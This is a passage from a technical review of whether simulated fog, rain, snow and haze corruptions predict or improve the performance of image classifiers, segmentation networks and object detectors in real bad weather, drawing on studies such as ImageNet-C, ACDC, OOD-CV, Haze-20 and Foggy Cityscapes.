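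The other two test sets gave the opposite result. One contains Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, which a classifier has to sort into 20 types of business. After training on pictures from North America, the ordinary network got 27.2% wrong on similar pictures and 56.7% wrong on pictures from France. AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The other contains pictures of clothing at unusual sizes, angles and zooms. Every method did about as well on it as its score on ordinary clothing pictures would suggest.

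Taori and colleagues later added the DeepAugment models to their collection and found much the same. On ImageNet-R, a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and the matching ResNet-50 had 10.2. Only some models trained on extra data and some adversarially trained models did better. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment provided no effective robustness. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35 across all non-ordinary models, but 0.76 when models that used adversarial training or more data were excluded.

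The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts but draw different conclusions. Simulated corruptions seem to be a fair test for shifts in an image's texture and fine detail, such as blur and painting, but a poor one for shifts in what the picture contains or how it is arranged.

Real fog removes fine detail, and real snow also covers the road and the roofs of cars. Neither group tested photographs of real fog, rain or snow. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as an open question whether ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as snow and fog, approximate real ones. Their evidence for a match comes from blur.

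### Choosing corruptions that predict better

A third group asked whether some sets of corruptions predict natural shifts better than others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and sorted them by how much training on one helps with another. For each pair, they calculated an overlapping score:

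$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{0}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{0}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{0}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{0}}\right)\right\}.$$

Here $R$ is a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. Network $m_1$ was trained on corruption $c_1$, network $m_2$ on $c_2$, and network 0 only on clean images. The first fraction is the gain in $R$ on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain from training on $c_2$ itself. For example, if $R$ on $c_2$ is 0.5 for network 0, 0.7 for $m_1$ and 0.9 for $m_2$, the fraction is 0.2/0.4, or one half.

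A clustering program then split the 40 corruptions into six categories. Five make intuitive sense: changes of position and shape, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet classifiers lost to each corruption. The average correlation between the losses from two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

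Next, they built thousands of random test suites and compared each classifier's accuracy loss on every suite with its loss on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches.

| Test suite | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 6 | 0.694 |
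| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted performance on real photographs slightly better than ImageNet-C's 15 did. Balance among categories also helped, since the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption suites so that some categories dominated. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C had a higher correlation than the new suites (0.857 against 0.785 for the largest suite), and Laugros and colleagues couldn't explain why.

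These correlations are far higher than Taori's 0.24 mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, not effective robustness. They say this is fair if the models have comparable clean accuracy, and that theirs do. But their models range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs, and in Taori's list such networks have clean accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2%. Some of the correlation therefore probably reflects general model quality. The comparison between suites is more trustworthy because every suite was compared using the same 21 models, though the differences are small. None of the five natural test sets is about weather.

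### Real fog, rain, snow and night

Testing the simulated weather effects directly requires labelled photographs of real weather. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 of them for the semantic segmentation dataset *ACDC*: 1,000 in fog, 1,000 in rain, 1,000 in snow and 1,006 at night. They drove around Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. Each recording has only one condition, so the fog photographs were taken in daytime and without rain.

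Sakaridis and colleagues also drove every route again in clear daylight and used satellite positioning to match each bad-weather picture to a clear one from nearly the same spot. Annotators first labelled the pixels they were sure of, then used the clear picture and the original video to work out what the fog or darkness had hidden. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per picture, or more than 13,000 hours for the whole set.

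ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, the standard collection of 5,000 finely labelled street scenes from Germany and nearby countries, nearly all in good conditions. A network can therefore be trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC. One ordinary network scored an mIoU of 38.0 across the four conditions this way. That score reflects other differences as well as weather, because ACDC has a different camera and Swiss roads, and the camera sat behind the windscreen for fog, rain and snow.

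Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used ACDC to check the simulations. They tested each segmentation network, trained on Cityscapes, on both ACDC and the Cityscapes validation images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions added. They used only severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. Their list for Cityscapes has 26 combinations of segmentation method and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), some tested at two image sizes.

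The table gives the correlation between mIoU on the simulated images and on the real ones. The last column is a rough 95% range from the standard formula, which assumes the 26 networks are independent. Many of them are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Simulated corruption | Real photographs | Correlation | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
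| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Snow is the clear success, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that simulated and real snow look different to a person. Based on the squared correlations, performance on simulated snow accounts for about 75% of the variation between networks in performance on real snow, while the figure for fog is about 12%. The fog data are compatible with no relationship. The poor result for brightness is unsurprising, since that corruption only makes pictures lighter. Rain has no row because ImageNet-C contains no rain, so the rainy photographs count only toward the overall figure.

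The weak result for fog is consistent with how ImageNet-C simulates it. The simulated fog fades near and far objects alike, while real fog mainly hides distant ones. A network that is good at recognising washed-out cars nearby may have no advantage at recognising faint shapes far away.

Simulated fog that accounts for distance might better predict performance in real fog, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test this. The same group's larger study, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), tested distance-based fog for object detection on COCO, but without comparing it with real fog. Scores on the flat and distance-based corruptions were highly correlated overall, though detectors failed almost completely in the distance-based fog.

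### Can simulated images replace real ones?

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation of 0.759 that researchers don't need to photograph real conditions. That conclusion is much stronger than their evidence supports.

The main problem is that they compare raw mIoU without adjusting for how well each network does on clear images. Their networks range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). A newer and better network will probably do better in simulated snow, real snow and sunshine, and this alone would produce a strong correlation between simulated and real scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* is consistent with this. Across 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, those with better scores on clean images generally did better on corrupted ones, and networks with transformer backbones (a newer type of design) did better than those with convolutional ones.

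Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well the mIoU on clear Cityscapes images predicts the mIoU on ACDC. If it predicts it just as well as the mIoU on corrupted images does, the corrupted images add nothing. The comparison matters because on ImageNet, clean accuracy alone predicted ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. After Taori and colleagues accounted for clean accuracy, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

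General quality can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, simulated fog should predict results in real fog about as well as simulated snow predicts results in real snow. The gap between the correlations for fog (0.349) and snow (0.867) suggests that the snow corruption measures something that matters in real snow, or at least that the fog corruption measures something that doesn't matter in real fog. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect a network in similar ways, but frost may also just be a better test of general quality. Calculating the same correlations after subtracting each network's expected score, as Taori and colleagues did, would help to tell these explanations apart.

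A perfect correlation would show only that the simulation ranks networks correctly. If every network scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would be 1, but a carmaker that relied on the simulation would overestimate its system's score by 20 points. Only real photographs could reveal that simulated fog predicts performance in real fog poorly, because the simulated images alone gave no reason to trust the snow results more than the fog results.

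Making simulated weather look realistic doesn't guarantee that scores on it predict performance on real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range found in real bad-weather photographs. Its developers say this checks only those statistics, not whether the simulated weather ranks models as real weather would. Conversely, Agnihotri's simulated snow looks unrealistic but ranks models well.

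None of these correlations shows that training on simulated weather helps in real weather. Agnihotri's networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, so their scores in simulated snow show how they handle an effect they had not seen in training. The blur results hint that gains from training may only partly carry over, since the augmentation methods helped two to three times as much on simulated blur as on real blur. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on simulated fog did not clearly outperform detectors trained in clear weather when tested in real fog.

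## Do classifiers trained with augmentation cope better with real weather?

In the main test on photographs of real bad weather, augmentation raised accuracy by three to six points, though part of the largest gain came from a network that was better at recognising objects in any weather. None of the augmentations in that test added fog, rain or snow. Nobody appears to have published the more direct experiment of training an object classifier on simulated weather and testing it on photographs of real weather. The nearest study placed a network trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions in front of a classifier, and gained about four points in real haze.

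### The OOD-CV photographs

Measuring the effect of weather requires photographs in which only the weather is unusual. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected such photographs for ten classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.

The training data came from PASCAL3D+, a collection of labelled photographs from two standard sets, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. To find unusual photographs, the researchers searched the web for a class name plus a word likely to bring up something odd, such as "car" with "hotdog". They sorted the results by what was unusual (the object's shape, pose or texture, its surroundings, or the weather) and discarded pictures that were unusual in more than one way. Three annotators then removed any training photographs that looked too much like the unusual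 ones. The final set of unusual photographs contains 2,632 images, 573 of them in the weather group.

Each network was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained for 100 passes over 8,532 PASCAL3D+ photographs. The researchers kept another 2,133 as an ordinary test set. They cropped every photograph to the box around its object, so a picture of a snowy car included little of the street. ImageNet almost certainly contains some fog and snow, so real weather was probably rare but not absent in the networks' training.

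The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Gap | Gain in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 85.2% | 69.2% | 16.0 | – |
| Style transfer | 86.4% | 73.6% | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| AugMix | 87.6% | 75.2% | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.7% | 72.6% | 11.1 | 3.4 |

Weather was the most damaging of the five kinds of change for the network trained without special augmentation. That network misclassified 30.8% of the bad-weather photographs, and the one trained with AugMix misclassified 24.8%, about a fifth fewer. The adversarially trained network had the smallest gap in accuracy between the two sets of photographs, but the AugMix network was more accurate on both, so it is the best choice among these networks.

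### How much of the gain is general accuracy?

AugMix also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.4 points, so 3.6 points of the 6.0-point gain are specific to bad weather.

Subtraction slightly overstates AugMix's weather-specific benefit, because a point is easier to gain at 69% than at 85%. The log-odds scale that Taori and colleagues used for effective robustness corrects for this. If AugMix had raised the network's accuracy by the same amount on that scale in both conditions, accuracy in bad weather would have risen from 69.2% to 73.4%. By this estimate, 4.2 of the 6.0 points reflect better general accuracy and only 1.8 are specific to weather.

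Taori and colleagues fitted a line through dozens of models, whereas this calculation assumes that the two accuracies change in equal steps. The one available check uses a later version of OOD-CV, which includes MobileNetV3, a smaller network also trained without special augmentation. Starting from ResNet-50's scores there, the rule predicts 65.1% for MobileNetV3 in bad weather, and the network got 64.7%.

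By the same calculation, style transfer scores 2.3 points higher in bad weather than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Adversarial training scores 5.9 points higher, because it gained in bad weather while losing on ordinary photographs. Its result is surprising because adversarially trained networks do so badly on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, which resembles its fog. OOD-CV has only one score for all bad weather, so the gain may have come from snow or rain rather than fog.

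### Sampling error and the missing furniture

With 573 photographs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The difference between two networks would have a standard error of about 2.6 points if they were tested on separate photographs, and probably somewhat less here because they were tested on the same ones. AugMix's six-point gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.6-point difference between AugMix and style transfer could easily be. The 1.8 and 2.3 points that remain after allowing for general accuracy are no larger than the standard error.

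Zhao and colleagues give an average of 52 photographs per class across all five kinds of change. In the weather group, seven classes have between 30 photographs (buses) and 113 (bicycles) each. The group has no photographs of chairs, dining tables or sofas, which people rarely photograph in bad weather.

Unlike the weather set, the ordinary test set includes furniture. Networks probably confuse chairs, sofas and dining tables with one another more often than they confuse boats with buses. If so, the network's accuracy on the vehicles in the ordinary test set is above 85.2%, and bad weather lowers it by more than 16 points.

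### "Only marginal effects"

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current methods "have only marginal effects, and can even reduce robustness". This is a fair description of two of the five kinds of change. AugMix lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on unusual shapes and 0.5 on unusual poses, and the other two methods also made both slightly worse. But AugMix raised accuracy by 6.0 points in bad weather, 5.9 on unusual textures and 3.9 on unusual surroundings. Zhao and colleagues draw the same distinction in their discussion, explaining that these methods change how a training picture looks but not the geometry of the object in it.

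A six-point gain is large compared with what most methods achieve on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, but small compared with the 16-point drop in bad weather. AugMix still leaves a gap of more than 12 points.

### A larger second version

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) more than doubled the weather group to 1,282 examples, partly by searching in Chinese on Baidu. The group now includes all ten classes, but only 15 dining tables and 12 sofas. The training recipe also changed. It started with a much higher learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) and replaced adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with fractals and other abstract pictures. The last column of the table repeats the log-odds calculation.

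| Training | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Gap | Gain in bad weather | Beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 83.9% | 71.5% | 12.4 | – | – |
| Style transfer | 81.2% | 69.8% | 11.4 | −1.7 | 2.3 |
| AugMix | 84.5% | 74.5% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| PixMix | 85.3% | 75.6% | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

AugMix's gain is half what it was, and style transfer now makes the network worse in both conditions. The photographs and the training recipe both changed, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. Weather also seems less damaging than before. Of the six kinds of change in the new version, only unusual poses reduced ResNet-50's accuracy less than weather did.

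The last column is steadier, with a weather-specific advantage of about two points for both AugMix and style transfer in each version of the benchmark. The standard error of a single accuracy is now about 1.3 points, so no single figure in that column is convincing, but they all have the same sign and nearly the same size. I think that general augmentation gives a classifier a small advantage in bad weather, and that the rest of its gain rises and falls with its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

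None of these methods simulates fog, rain or snow, so OOD-CV tests augmentation in general. Training on simulated weather could work better, because training on a corruption helps most with similar effects, but it may not if the simulation doesn't resemble real weather closely enough.

### Training on real haze

Experiments with real haze show how much classifiers could improve. *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Haze-20, a set of 4,610 hazy photographs from the internet in 20 classes, including birds, bridges and traffic lights. It also introduced HazeClear-20, which has 3,000 clear photographs of the same classes. A companion paper, *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018), reports results for a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and then trained further on each set.

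| Further training on | Accuracy on clear photographs | Accuracy in real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 98.0% | 62.3% |
| Hazy photographs | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| Both | 97.7% | 76.7% |

Training on just 2,000 real hazy photographs raised accuracy in haze by 19 points, about three times AugMix's best gain in bad weather, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison. Training on both sets kept most of that gain and barely reduced accuracy on clear photographs.

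The same researchers also used the physical fog formula, with estimated distances, to add simulated haze to Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes. A VGG-16 trained on clear photographs classified 81.0% of clear photographs correctly, but only 33.0% of those with the densest haze. Training on a mixture of all haze levels raised accuracy on the densest haze to 69.2%, while accuracy on clear photographs fell only to 79.7%.

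Training on simulated haze worked very well on simulated haze, but the paper did not test a network trained that way on Haze-20. It could have done so by adding simulated haze to the HazeClear-20 training photographs, which would have shown directly whether this training helps with real haze.

The answer might have been disappointing, because their program uses normalised distances instead of metres. If these run from 0 to 1 within each picture, then at a haze setting of 3 the farthest point always keeps 5% of its contrast, whether it is a mountain or the wall behind a dog. Real haze is almost never thick enough to do that across a room.

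### The nearest direct test

Pei and colleagues also tried removing the haze first, using eight published programs. They found little benefit over training and testing on the hazy photographs, perhaps because removing haze adds no information to a picture.

In *URIE*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained a small network of the same name to rewrite each picture before it reaches a classifier. They corrupted each ImageNet training photograph with one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including fog, snow and frost, at a random severity. URIE learned to rewrite the picture so that a ResNet-50 with fixed parameters would label it correctly. This tests whether learning from simulated corruptions helps a classifier in real haze, though it isn't data augmentation in the usual sense because only URIE, not the classifier, learns from the corrupted pictures.

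| Test photographs | ResNet-50 alone | With URIE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 15 training corruptions | 40.6% | 55.1% | 14.5 |
| ImageNet, the four extra corruptions | 49.1% | 56.5% | 7.4 |
| Haze-20, real haze | 57.0% | 60.8% | 3.8 |
| HazeClear-20 | 97.9% | 97.6% | −0.3 |

URIE's gain in real haze is about a quarter of its gain on the training corruptions, and half of its gain on corruptions it was not trained on. The first two rows are averages over many corruptions, so they don't show the gain on simulated fog alone. Haze-20 has enough photographs that the 3.8-point gain is probably not due to chance.

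The training goal mattered as much as the images. Son and colleagues trained the same network on the same corrupted photographs, but to restore the original pixels instead of to help the classifier. This version gained 3.9 points on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions used in training but lost 3.6 points in real haze.

### Traffic signs with simulated weather

Traffic signs seem well suited to a direct test, because there are few classes and drivers have to read them in any weather. The usual dataset is CURE-TSR ("Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition"), which has more than two million pictures of 14 kinds of sign. Its "real" signs come from videos filmed on Belgian roads and its "unreal" ones from a video-game engine (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017).

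The dataset's name is misleading about weather, because the weather is simulated in both halves. Temel and colleagues added rain, snow, haze and nine other conditions with Adobe After Effects, a film-effects program. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), on the larger dataset from which they cropped the signs, describes how they made these effects. Rain is a layer of falling drops with a bluish tint, snow is a layer of flakes with a white glow, and haze combines a partly transparent gradient with smoothing and changes to exposure, brightness and contrast. They also moved the haze gradient by hand in each frame to suggest depth. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) notes that every condition except snow had appeared in earlier datasets of real traffic. This shows that the conditions are relevant, but it doesn't show that the simulations match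 them.

Temel and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clear pictures of real signs. Adding 3,080 copies with simulated conditions lowered average accuracy by 0.45 points. They think the copies didn't help because they came from signs already in the training set. Adding the same number of game-engine signs with simulated conditions raised average accuracy by 2.4 points in snow, 2.8 in rain and 2.2 in haze. The added signs didn't include haze, so that gain must have come from other effects, and Temel and colleagues suggest blur and overexposure. All of the tests used simulated conditions, so the better performance they report in "real-world scenarios" is on real signs with weather simulated in After Effects.

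### Model-based robust training

The most elaborate attempt to train classifiers for bad weather also relied on CURE-TSR. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, start from the idea that nobody can write down a formula for turning a clear picture into a snowy one, but a network can learn to do it from examples. Their method has two steps:

1. Train a generative network $G$ on unlabelled pictures with and without the weather. It takes a clear picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $\delta$, and draws a version of $x$ in that weather. Changing $\delta$ changes the weather, for example from light snow to heavy snow.
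2. Train the classifier on the pictures that $G$ produces, choosing the $\delta$ that gives the classifier most trouble.

Written out for $n$ training pictures, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x_j,\delta),\,y_j\big)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed weather settings. This is adversarial training with one change. The opponent can't alter pixels freely and has to pick the worst weather that $G$ can draw. In the simplest version, the program draws several random settings for each batch of pictures and trains on the set with the highest loss.

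For the traffic signs, $G$ learned from clear pictures (level 0) and pictures at level 2 of CURE-TSR's five levels of difficulty. The classifier then trained on labelled clear signs and on $G$'s versions of them. The two networks used for comparison also trained on labelled signs at level 2, which gave them an advantage. The table gives accuracy at level 5, which was not in any network's training data.

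| Simulated condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Model-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

These big gains show that training on mild simulated weather can prepare a classifier for severe simulated weather of the same kind.

Robey and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet-C. They trained $G$ on ten classes, then trained and tested a ResNet-50 on 50 others. This time the training used randomly drawn weather instead of the worst. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1% in simulated snow, from 16.3% to 36.0% in frost and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. AugMix did better in fog, at 29.1%, but scored 1.1% in snow, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. Something probably went wrong in the AugMix runs, so the comparison with AugMix is weak evidence.

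The paper's tests on snow, haze, rain and fog all use simulated weather, although its subtitle refers to generalisation to "natural" data. Since $G$ needs no labels, it could instead learn from ordinary photographs of real snow. A test on OOD-CV's weather group would then show whether the gains carry over from After Effects simulations to real weather.

### Why direct tests are scarce

Labelled photographs of single objects in bad weather are hard to find. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), a study of traffic-sign recognition, used five datasets from several countries, including the standard German and Belgian ones. All five were collected in sunny weather, and the paper lists rain, fog and snow as future work.

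Research on plant disease has the same gap. In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to 4,000 photographs of mango leaves and compared five classifiers trained on clean pictures. A small network designed for mango leaves had the lowest mCE, computed with ResNet-101 as the baseline instead of AlexNet. None of the photographs shows real bad weather. Mango trees grow mainly in the tropics and subtropics, so a score that includes snow and frost is an odd measure of how well a phone app would work in an orchard, where rain and wet leaves matter more.

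Driving research has far more photographs of real bad weather, but the training experiments that Ruck and colleagues review in that field concern detection and segmentation. *A-BDD* (2024), a set of driving photographs with simulated weather and lighting, did use a classifier, but to test the simulation itself. The classifier learned to name the weather in real photographs from ACDC. The developers reasoned that if it also recognised simulated weather, the simulation must share some features with real weather. The results suggested to them that it does. However, A-BDD's pictures often mix signs of fog and rain, such as puddles and overcast skies, so it is often unclear which label would be right. A network can also recognise fog by its grey haze alone, so recognising simulated fog is little evidence that training on it would help a network find a car.

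## What happens when driving systems are trained on simulated fog, rain and snow?

Driving systems trained on simulated weather get much better in that same simulated weather, but they usually improve only a little in real weather, and sometimes not at all. The evidence comes from object detection, usually scored by mAP, and semantic segmentation, usually scored by mIoU. Both scores are given here out of 100.

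These results bear on classifiers because detectors and segmentation networks usually start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and fog removes the same edges and textures from a car whether the network has to name it, box it or label its pixels. But a street scene contains many small objects far from the camera, where fog is thickest, while an ImageNet photograph usually has one large subject nearby. Detectors can also miss an object altogether, which is an error classifiers can't make. Classifiers may also have less to gain from simulated weather, since ImageNet probably includes more bad weather than Cityscapes does.

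### Depth-based fog, tested on real fog

An early test came from Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. They used the physical fog model, in which contrast falls with distance, so they needed the distance to everything in each Cityscapes photograph. Cityscapes has a second view of every scene from a camera beside the first, and a program can estimate distance from the differences between the two views. The estimates have large holes and errors, which Sakaridis and colleagues repaired in four steps:

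1. Cut the picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour.
2. Fit a flat plane to the distances in every patch that has enough reliable ones.
3. Give each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour.
4. Compute how much light gets through the fog at each pixel, then smooth the result without blurring it across the edges of objects.

Foggy Cityscapes simulates fog in several versions, with visibility from about 600 metres down to 50. For their best set, the researchers kept only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled photographs, mainly those with overcast skies, because sunny scenes have hard shadows.

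Foggy Driving is a set of 101 real foggy photographs, half taken with a phone camera around Zurich and half collected from the web. A segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images scored an mIoU of 34.9 on this set, and 37.8 after a short period of further training on 498 photographs with simulated fog. A newer network, RefineNet, rose from 44.3 to 46.3.

RefineNet reached 49.7 when Sakaridis and colleagues added 20,000 more foggy pictures without human labels. They labeled each foggy picture with a clear-weather network's predictions for the clear version. Some of the gain may come from the extra street scenes and not from the fog. Training on the same pictures without fog would have separated the two effects, but they didn't report that.

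Small choices in training mattered as much as the fog did. Training the older network on the same 498 foggy pictures raised its score from 34.9 to 37.8 when the learning rate shrank during training, but lowered it to 34.4 when the rate stayed constant. A cruder way of filling gaps in the distance data gave 36.2. Fog with a visibility of 150 metres gave 36.1, against 37.8 for 300 metres, and Sakaridis and colleagues infer from this that their real photographs mostly show light or medium fog.

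Detection improved less evenly. On the 33 photographs with full labels, training on simulated light fog raised a detector's average precision on cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but left people at 10.3. The score over all eight classes rose from 11.1 to 11.7, which means very little with 33 photographs.

*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) later replaced the real photographs with 25,000 foggy street scenes generated entirely by computer. Training on these scenes gave better segmentation in real fog than earlier approaches, and combining them with the earlier data did better still. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) trained a network first on simulated fog, then on real foggy pictures as well.

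### Rendered rain, tested on real rain

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because nearby drops show up as separate streaks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, handled near and distant drops differently. Distant drops are too small to see one by one, and together they act like thin fog. The share of light that gets through is

$$t=e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d},$$

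where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and $d$ is the distance in kilometres. In rain of 50 millimetres an hour, which is heavy, a car 100 metres away keeps about 65% of its contrast, against 5% in fog with 100 metres of visibility.

For nearer drops, a physics program calculates each one's path while the shutter is open. The renderer then picks a matching streak from a library, adjusts its brightness to the light in the scene, and blurs it if it is out of focus. The method doesn't draw wet surfaces or splashes, so the roads still look dry.

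Halder and colleagues found that networks trained on simulated rain from the start failed to learn, so they took networks that already worked in clear weather and trained them further on simulated rain of 25, 50, 75 and finally 100 millimetres an hour, with 1,000 images at each step. They tested these networks on nuScenes, a driving dataset that includes real rain. A detector's mAP rose from 10.1 to 11.6 in rain and from 19.5 to 20.1 in clear weather, so less than one point of the gain in rain was specific to rain.

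Segmentation improved far more, with average precision in real rain rising from 18.7 to 25.6, though the clear-weather score fell from 40.8 to 39.0. nuScenes had no segmentation labels, so the researchers labelled 25 rainy and 25 clear pictures themselves. The gain in rain is encouraging but could easily shrink on a larger set.

The follow-up, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), compared rendered rain with rain from CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to convert pictures from one type to another using unmatched examples, in this case clear and rainy nuScenes photographs. In the same study, 67 people rated how realistic each kind of rain looked. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, real rain photographs scored 0.77.

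| Further training of the detector | Realism of the rain | mAP, clear | mAP, real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Rendered rain | 0.44 | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| CycleGAN rain | 0.68 | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Both together | 0.52 | 30.6 | 19.7 |

The rain that people found most convincing helped the detector least. CycleGAN is good at wet roads and gloomy light, but it tends to blur the whole picture and draws hardly any falling rain. It is still a little odd that the rendered streaks helped, since the rainy nuScenes photographs show dark skies and out-of-focus drops on the lens but no falling rain. Training on the streaks may have taught the detector to cope with low contrast and partly covered objects.

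The paper calls the improvements "still quite modest". Training on rendered rain recovered 3.4 of the 16.2 points between the clear and rainy scores. These figures are uncertain because one table gives the original detector 24.7 in clear weather and 11.1 in rain, while the text and another table give the scores used here.

### Stylised training and the weather in BDD100K

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, used style transfer instead of training on weather, adding a repainted copy of each training photograph. They then tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, on simulated weather and on real weather from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos with weather labels.

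| Training photographs | Clear | Rainy | Snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear weather | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary and stylised | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 |
| Stylised only | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 |

Rain made almost no difference to the ordinary detector's score, and snow lowered it by about four points. Michaelis and colleagues warn that the weather in BDD100K is often mild, and that many "rainy" pictures show a wet road but no rain. Adding stylised copies of the training images raised the score by 0.4 points in rain and 0.6 in snow, which is too little to support a strong conclusion. At night, the ordinary detector's score fell from 30.0 to 21.5, and adding the stylised copies raised it by one point.

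The results on Foggy Cityscapes look much better. In fog with 150 metres of visibility, the ordinary detector scored 18.7, or 51% of its clean score of 36.4. The detector also trained on stylised copies scored 26.2, or 72% of its clean score. The detector trained only on stylised pictures kept 79% of its clean score, but that score was 28.5, so it did worse than the detector trained on both, in fog and in clear weather.

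Michaelis and colleagues count Foggy Cityscapes among their tests of natural distortions, but it consists of real street photographs with fog added by a program that Sakaridis and colleagues wrote. The rise from 51% to 72% therefore shows that stylised training helps with a second, more careful simulation of fog, one that takes distance into account. It is little evidence of a benefit in real fog, and the gains on real rain and snow in the same paper were less than a tenth as large.

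### Clear2Fog

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Its program, Clear2Fog, estimates distance from a single photograph and applies the physical fog model. Older programs often tint fog blue by copying the colour of a clear sky, so Clear2Fog keeps the fog a neutral grey and takes its brightness from more than 2,000 photographs of real fog.

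The developers made foggy copies of 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded by Waymo's cars. They trained one set of Faster R-CNN detectors on the clear images, one on fog with 150 metres of visibility, and one on a mixture from 50 to 300 metres. Neither foggy training set included clear images. They tested the detectors on 1,140 real photographs from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in another part of the world. The table gives mAP, averaged over three training runs.

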